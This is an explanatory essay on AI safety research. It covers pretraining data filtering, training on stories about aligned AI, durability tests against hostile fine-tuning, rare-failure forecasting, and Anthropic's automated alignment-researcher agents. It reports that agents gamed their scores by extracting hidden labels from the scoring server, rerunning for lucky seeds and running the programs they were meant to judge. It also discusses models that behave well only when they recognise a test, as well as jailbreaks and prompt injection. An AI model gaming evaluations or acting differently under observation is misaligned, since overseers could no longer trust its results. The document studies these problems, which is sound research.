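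Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields has worked, while filtering narrow topics or toxic language has not produced durable safeguards. In one case, filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. This review and *Deep Ignorance* have the same first two authors, Casper and O'Brien, so evidence from other groups is especially useful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual tokens instead of whole documents and finds that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. It also warns that models much larger than the ones tested might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

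*DETER* (2026) trains the model against unwanted text during pretraining, in addition to filtering it out. Its largest model had about a billion parameters, and the unwanted text was about ordinary medicine. Token filtering alone matched this method sooner in the larger model than in the smaller one, so the extra training may help less at full scale.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A developer might instead influence tendencies by adding text to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how AI systems behave partly from what it reads about them.

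The researchers compared four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training text. One used ordinary data, and another used data without most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added artificial articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1% of the data. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

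The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. An aligned AI system does what its developers and users intend, while a misaligned one might deceive them or resist being shut down. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

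| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the added documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results in the held-out column rule out the simplest explanation, that the model had read about the same scenarios. The test is still narrow, because one language model wrote all the questions in the same two-option format.

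All four models then went through identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. Post-training alone had not closed the gap, but Tice and colleagues note that their post-training data mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary data.

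Tice and colleagues describe the loss of capability as minimal because the average score over seven benchmarks fell by only two to four percentage points, but some individual scores fell further. With the documents added throughout training, the score fell from 85% to 74% on a test of school science and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they cannot tell how much of these drops was due to chance.

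Adding the documents to an existing model only in the last 1% of training led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were added throughout training. If this result holds generally, a developer can get most of the benefit of the full method without pretraining a new model.

Tests on larger models have been less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on the same documents after pretraining, and then trained it to reason. On the original questions, the stories of aligned AI still helped, though less than before. On more realistic chat tests, training on stories of aligned rather than misaligned AI made little consistent difference. When the model acted as an agent, its average scores were no different from those of a model trained on neither. OpenAI left out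 safety training to isolate the effect, and tested only the late version of the method. Nobody has published a test of the full version on a model of that size.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how much contrary training the late version can withstand. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter also brought the most profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13%. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now calls the method "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through commercial post-training.

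### What the slow route costs, and the case for late fixes

Filtering takes much less compute if the developer does it before pretraining, when it uses the 0.83% of training compute that O'Brien and colleagues measured. Filtering the data for a finished model also requires another pretraining run, which brings the total to about 120 times the compute of the filter alone. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, and their models were tiny by commercial standards. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that the filter failed, and then have to start over. A filter can also remove useful knowledge, which is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

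The strongest argument for late fixes is that nobody can foresee every hazard before pretraining begins. A developer can patch a finished model or withdraw it as soon as a problem appears. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Developers can also filter what goes into and comes out of the model, and monitor how people use it. Even so, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. Extra safeguards help less if they all miss the same attacks, which is a risk when they rely on similar methods.

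This argument works for closed models, but people who download an open-weight model can switch off filters added after training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A safeguard for such a model has to last, which makes filtering the training data easier to justify. A developer about to pretrain a closed model can reasonably filter the data and also rely on later fixes, because filtering takes little extra effort at that point and the fixes can deal with problems that appear after release.

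### What a durability test can certify

A durability test, which tries to restore a dangerous capability through further training, can prove that a safeguard is weak but cannot prove that it is strong. If one attempt succeeds after n steps, the minimum number of steps needed is at most n. If an attempt has failed after 10,000 steps, a better choice of data and settings could still restore the capability in 50.

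O'Brien and colleagues accept this limit and say that other forms of tampering would probably work better than theirs. They ran hostile training four times on the same text, using two ways of updating the weights. Casper and colleagues add that safeguards that survive one kind of modification often fail against another, and that researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning. Results also vary with the training settings, and researchers measure the effort in different units, which makes papers hard to compare. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

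A durability test can support a stronger claim about ordinary customers than about attackers, who search for the worst case. A developer could randomly sample 300 of the fine-tuning jobs that customers run and repeat the safety measurements after each. If the safeguard survived all 300, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that fewer than about 1% of such jobs break it. The bound would no longer apply if customers began to fine-tune the model in new ways.

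The developer also has to measure the model's behaviour, because it can change while the model's statements stay the same. After the 164 contrary examples, Baines and colleagues' model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. It would have passed a durability test made up of questions about its principles, even though it now usually chose profit when dispatching ships.

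## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Checking 300 fine-tuning jobs can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but that is not enough assurance for a system such as an aircraft. When a system must almost never fail, the full method is to run it under normal conditions until it has failed often enough to estimate the failure rate, or has run without failure long enough to show that failures are very rare. For some systems this would take thousands of years. Importance sampling saves time by making failures artificially common. Another way is to measure how close a system comes to failing in a small test and extrapolate to far more uses.

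### The limits of plain testing

The best-known target for very rare failures comes from civil aviation, where a critical system should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours in 30 years, and at the target rate it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser target would make accidents likely. The requirement left out software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantified the other risks.

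By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion hours without a failure to support this figure with 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years for one computer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), ask instead how long a tester would wait to see a single failure. In their example, the system may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average wait is:

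10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours ≈ 1.14 million years

Testing several copies at once divides the wait by the number of copies. Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and with ten the wait would still be 114,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini work out what someone should expect after a clean record. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

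t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of surviving a billion more is one in a million. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

A developer might look for this evidence in earlier products built with the same development method. If all n of those products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer with no prior opinion. Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will miss its target. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces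 of software are.

Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate had fallen steadily over six repairs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure how often each version fails, but not whether the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason,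 according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

Butler and Finelli show how easily a test could miss this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The developers might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

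These limits are less severe for software that runs rarely. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save little time. The tester also has to check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it.

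### 275 million miles without a death

Fatal car crashes are much more common than one per billion hours, but they are still too rare to count before a driverless car goes on sale. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many test miles a developer would need. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the developer needs n miles without a death, where:

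(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

This is the best case, in which no one dies. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

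The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini notes this in an exchange quoted by Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, while defending the RAND conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. A developer who updates the software during those 12.5 years has to argue that the earlier miles still count.

### Making dangerous situations common

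Most of those miles would be uneventful. Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on situations in which a crash is possible. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in real traffic, and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash rate is the sum over all situations:

crash rate = Σ p(x) × c(x)

The tester draws situations with different frequencies, q(x), that favour the dangerous ones. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as p(x)/q(x), which is small if the test made that situation much more common than it really is. The average result is:

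Σ q(x) × c(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) × c(x)

The q(x) cancels, so the average equals the real crash rate. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation where a crash can really happen.

For example, suppose that another vehicle cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000. The car crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million trips. The tester makes half of the test trips cut-ins, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A test of 10,000 trips contains about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, and gives:

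50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer. In normal traffic, the tester would need 50 million trips to see 50 crashes, or 5,000 times as many.

Now suppose that on one real trip in 100,000 a child runs out from behind a parked van, and the car hits the child half the time. This adds five crashes per million trips, so the true rate is six. If the simulator contains no children, the test will still give a rate of one per million, and running more simulated trips will only make the tester more certain of that wrong figure.

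Adding the child to the simulator helps only if the child appears often enough. Suppose it appears on one test trip in a million. Out of 200 tests of 10,000 trips each, about 199 will contain no crash involving the child and give an estimate of about one crash per million trips. The other test will contain one such crash, with a weight of 10, and give an estimate of about 1,000 per million. The average over all 200 tests is about six per million, so the estimate is still unbiased. But a developer who runs only one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is much too low.

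### Training traffic to test driverless cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to simulated traffic. This is harder than reweighting cut-ins because every nearby vehicle chooses a manoeuvre many times during a trip. The trip's weight is the product of p/q over all these choices. If the tester changes the probabilities of many choices, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless.

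Feng and colleagues therefore have the surrounding vehicles drive as they do in recorded human traffic almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move. The network learns through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it is rewarded for producing traffic that gives a precise estimate of the crash rate, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

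Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because most moments of driving have no bearing on a crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments from the training data and joins the ones that remain. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

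Feng and colleagues reported that, on a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% required 190 million tests of 400 metres each in normal traffic. With the trained traffic, it required 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, a more realistic length for a commute, the reduction was about 940-fold.

To check the weighted results, the researchers ran about 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic. Within the precision of the estimates, the weighted results matched those from normal traffic for the overall crash rate, the rate of each type of crash, and the distribution of speeds at impact. A different way of training the traffic underestimated the crash rate.

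They also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles as if they were on the road. It took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track in normal traffic. The speed-up of about 100,000 times is a calculated figure, because nobody could drive a real car through 20 million tests to check it.

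"Unbiased" in this work means that the trained traffic gives the same answer on average as the normal simulated traffic, not that either matches real roads. The simulation mainly varied road shape and the behaviour of other vehicles. It left out factors such as weather, so it cannot reveal that a car fails in heavy snow.

Feng and colleagues did not check their simulation against crash records from real roads. Their real-world figure for driverless cars is California's 2021 disengagement rate, which measures how often the system handed over control or a human took it. Leading cars had about one disengagement per 50,000 miles, while American drivers have about one crash per 530,000 miles. These rates are not directly comparable because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the disengagement rate biased.

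Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That was too little driving to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, but driverless fleets have driven much further since. By the RAND formula, about four million miles without an injury would show that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers do. A developer could therefore check a simulator's injury predictions long before its death predictions. Accurate injury predictions would be some reason to trust the simulator about deaths, but only if similar situations cause both.

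### Forecasting a language model's rarest failures

Importance sampling requires the tester to know how often each situation occurs, which is hard to establish for everything people might type into a chatbot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from near-failures instead. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

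A prompt that usually gets a safe answer may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
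2. Convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer prompt, such as one in 100,000, and convert its score back to a probability.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 succeeds with probability e⁻¹⁰, or once in 22,000 attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with probability e⁻⁵, or once in 150. If the exponent keeps halving, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will succeed 8% of the time (e^−2.5) and the most dangerous in 100,000 will succeed 29% of the time (e^−1.25). The developer would be warned about such prompts without having seen any prompt that succeeds even 1% of the time.

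The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues choose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, which is a plausible reason but not a proof. They suggest that later work test which distribution fits each case.

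Small errors in the slope can also matter. If the exponent in the example shrank to 60% at each step instead of 50%, one in 7 million prompts would succeed more than half the time, instead of one in 700,000.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In the main experiment, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They also forecast how often models would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the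 ten highest.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability, dangerous information | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices (none likely in the small test) | 0.19 | 0.28 |
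| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The new method is clearly better than the bell curve, but its errors are large for a release decision. Its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate: when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten.

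The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the bell curve's 72%. An average that ignores direction doesn't show this difference. This is a reason to prefer the 2026 scoring rule, which can penalise underestimates more heavily.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but their forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in only 75% of cases.

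The forecasts are already useful for planning tests. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to generate attacks with an expensive model or a larger number with a cheap one. The forecasts led to the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the figure rose to 79%. Mistakes here waste some computing time, but a wrong forecast before release could expose the public to harm.

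The longest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require six. They expect the method to extend that far because the line has to continue only a little further on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, since a line that fits moderately rare failures may not fit much rarer ones. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing a model gradually and checking the forecast at each stage.

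### When the model recognises the test

Jones and colleagues assume the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people put new models to new uses. A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem even if its users do nothing new.

Suppose that a model would misbehave on a task with probability p, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test with probability r, the tester measures:

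(1 − r) × p

If r is 90%, every measured probability is a tenth of its real value, which is a smaller error than the method's average error for dangerous information. If r is 99.99%, the measurements are too low by a factor of 10,000. If r is 100%, the tester measures zero and has nothing to extrapolate from. The missing child in the driving simulator caused the same failure. Misbehaviour that occurs only when the model believes it is in real use has no chance of appearing in the test, so no weighting can recover it.

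A developer who knew r could correct the forecast by dividing it by 1 − r, but r is difficult to measure. Models sometimes state that an environment is simulated, as they did when Anthropic replayed its cybersecurity incident, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The value of r may also vary by task. If the most dangerous tasks are also the most obviously artificial, the forecast will be least accurate for those tasks.

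A model can recognize a test only if the test differs from real use. If a developer tests the model on exact copies of randomly chosen recent user prompts, it cannot tell the copies from the originals. Jones and colleagues recommend building tests from past use or from a small trial release. They also suggest that, after release, developers track the highest elicitation probability among current prompts and forecast how much longer the risk will stay low.

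This works better for chatbots than for agents. A developer can send the same question to a chatbot 500 times, but an agent's task may involve live websites, company files and other people's replies. To repeat the task 500 times, the developer usually has to simulate these, and any flaw in the simulation can make it clear to the agent that it is being tested.

The comparison of simulated and real use for OpenAI's models suggests a way to look for this problem. If a misbehaviour is much more common after release than the simulation predicted, one possible cause is that the model recognised the simulation as a test. The developer can make that comparison only for failures that someone detects. A popular model could produce a one-in-a-billion failure every day, but the developer would have to find it among a billion harmless answers.

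## Two experiments in which AI agents did the safety research

In all the cases so far, people devised the faster method and ran the experiments that tested it. In 2026, Anthropic tried giving this work to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. A forerunner called A3 appeared in March, and Anthropic's two experiments followed in April and August.

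The full method here is research by experienced people. The agents are much cheaper and can try hundreds of ideas in the time a person needs for a few. But an agent that tries hundreds of ideas against the same score may also find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with safety. Both experiments therefore depend on how well the agents' methods do on tests the agents were not trying to pass.

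### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, their human trainers will be unable to check every answer. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label training examples for a stronger one. Ideally, the strong model learns the task from these labels without copying the mistakes in them.

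Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, the student had to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student trained by the teacher − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

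Each term is a model's performance on the test, such as its accuracy. Suppose that the teacher is right 60% of the time, and that the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 70% using the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap:

PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, that increase in PGR would raise accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and the search cost about $18,000.

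The agents had several advantages. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge essentially turned the test set into a validation set, data for choosing between methods. The agents' score of 0.97 is therefore not a held-out result, although they never saw the correct labels.

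People also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Their PGR was still almost three times the human figure, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

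### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgment before training, which was much poorer for code.

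The mathematics result is better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had developed the method on chat data. It also makes it unlikely that the agents' lead was luck. The code result shows that a method can still beat the human baseline on a new task but lose half its effect.

The final test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preferences between chatbot answers. The score on a held-out test rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates when the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the student's preferences.

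Wen and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have worked better. The result gives a developer no reason to adopt this method, but it leaves open whether the method that reached 0.97 would work in production. Wen and colleagues also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

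### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. On mathematics and code, they found patterns in the data that revealed the right labels, so the student did not need to learn from the teacher. Some repeated the training with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden labels from the scoring server's replies, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries.

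None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed some loopholes, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

Testing on a different kind of question did not reliably expose the problem either. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on test questions from other sources or at other difficulty levels, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They used chat preferences for the main search because that task was harder to game.

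### Repairing ten failures in small models

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical task. The agents had to retrain small open-weight models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included deception, invented facts, social bias, violations of privacy, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time:

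1. Four agents survey the published methods for reducing the failure.
2. Five research agents read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, and each chooses a method to try.
3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper before it has any results.
4. A monitoring model checks that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
5. The agent's program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
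6. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns the scores.
7. The agent shares the result with the others and starts again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

The rules forbade training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agents submitted the trained student model itself, instead of its answers as in April, and the evaluator ran the test. This made it harder to extract hidden labels.

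For each failure, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.8, c is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares:

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

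If one method closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks and another closes 90%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 60% for both. The geometric mean is 60% for the first but 42% for the second. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting point scores zero overall.

A method therefore scores higher if it works across all the benchmarks. For example, the best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures.

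### Tests the agents had not optimised for

Each failure had a held-out test that the agents never saw. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this test. That is a modest standard, because a method could meet it after losing most of its original gain. The held-out tests were also fairly similar to the benchmarks the agents used. For deception, both measured whether a model lies under pressure, and neither measured whether it follows an instruction to lie. For power seeking, the held-out test was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

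Using several benchmarks seems essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or website hijack a model, the best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so on one of them it did worse than no training. A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, showed a similar lack of transfer.

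The next test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a new scenario for each conversation, then scored the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, but did not use Petri scores to choose anything, so Petri is the cleaner test in the main experiment. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

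For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods that ranked lower on the leaderboard. The table gives the average Petri scores, where a lower score is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
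| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, methods from the middle of the leaderboard produced much safer models than those from the bottom, but methods from the top did little better than those from the middle. On deception, the top method was no better than the middle one. Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that models can learn only so much from these benchmarks and that models this small can become only so safe. With only four methods per failure, they cannot tell which explanation is right.

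The deception scores also suggest the benchmarks overstate the repair. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks in this run. Under the audit, the score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way to a perfect 1. The equivalent figure for prompt injection is 86%. The scales are not directly comparable, and Petri is stricter because it scores each conversation by its worst moment. But a developer who saw only the benchmark result would probably expect the model to be far more honest than the audit found.

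Finally, Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on. The methods still improved the held-out scores, and the larger models did at least as well under Petri as their untrained versions. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 result in April. But the original models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the largest model in this test had no more than about 33 billion.

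### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

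The researchers could not test their ideas and improve them, whereas the agents saw the score of every attempt. This disadvantage was particularly large because, under the geometric mean, an idea that helped on two benchmarks but slightly harmed a third scored zero. An agent could see the zero and fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general capabilities scored above zero.

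For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. The agents arrived at that version after many attempts, while the researcher had only one.

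The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The real methods differ in quality, so the bias is probably smaller. The human ideas benefited less from luck because there were only about four per failure, and Chen and colleagues trained each one three times.

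Anthropic's summary gives a much larger difference between agents and humans than the paper does when it compares the best result from each. The summary contrasts the agents' 85% on deception with an average of 20% for proposals by six researchers. The 85% averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% includes weak human proposals as well as strong ones. The summary also describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether this means 20 percent or 20 percentage points, the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap.

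Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods. The cost makes this attractive. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour per agent for the use of the model, excluding the cost of the graphics processors. One human idea could cost up to $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid.

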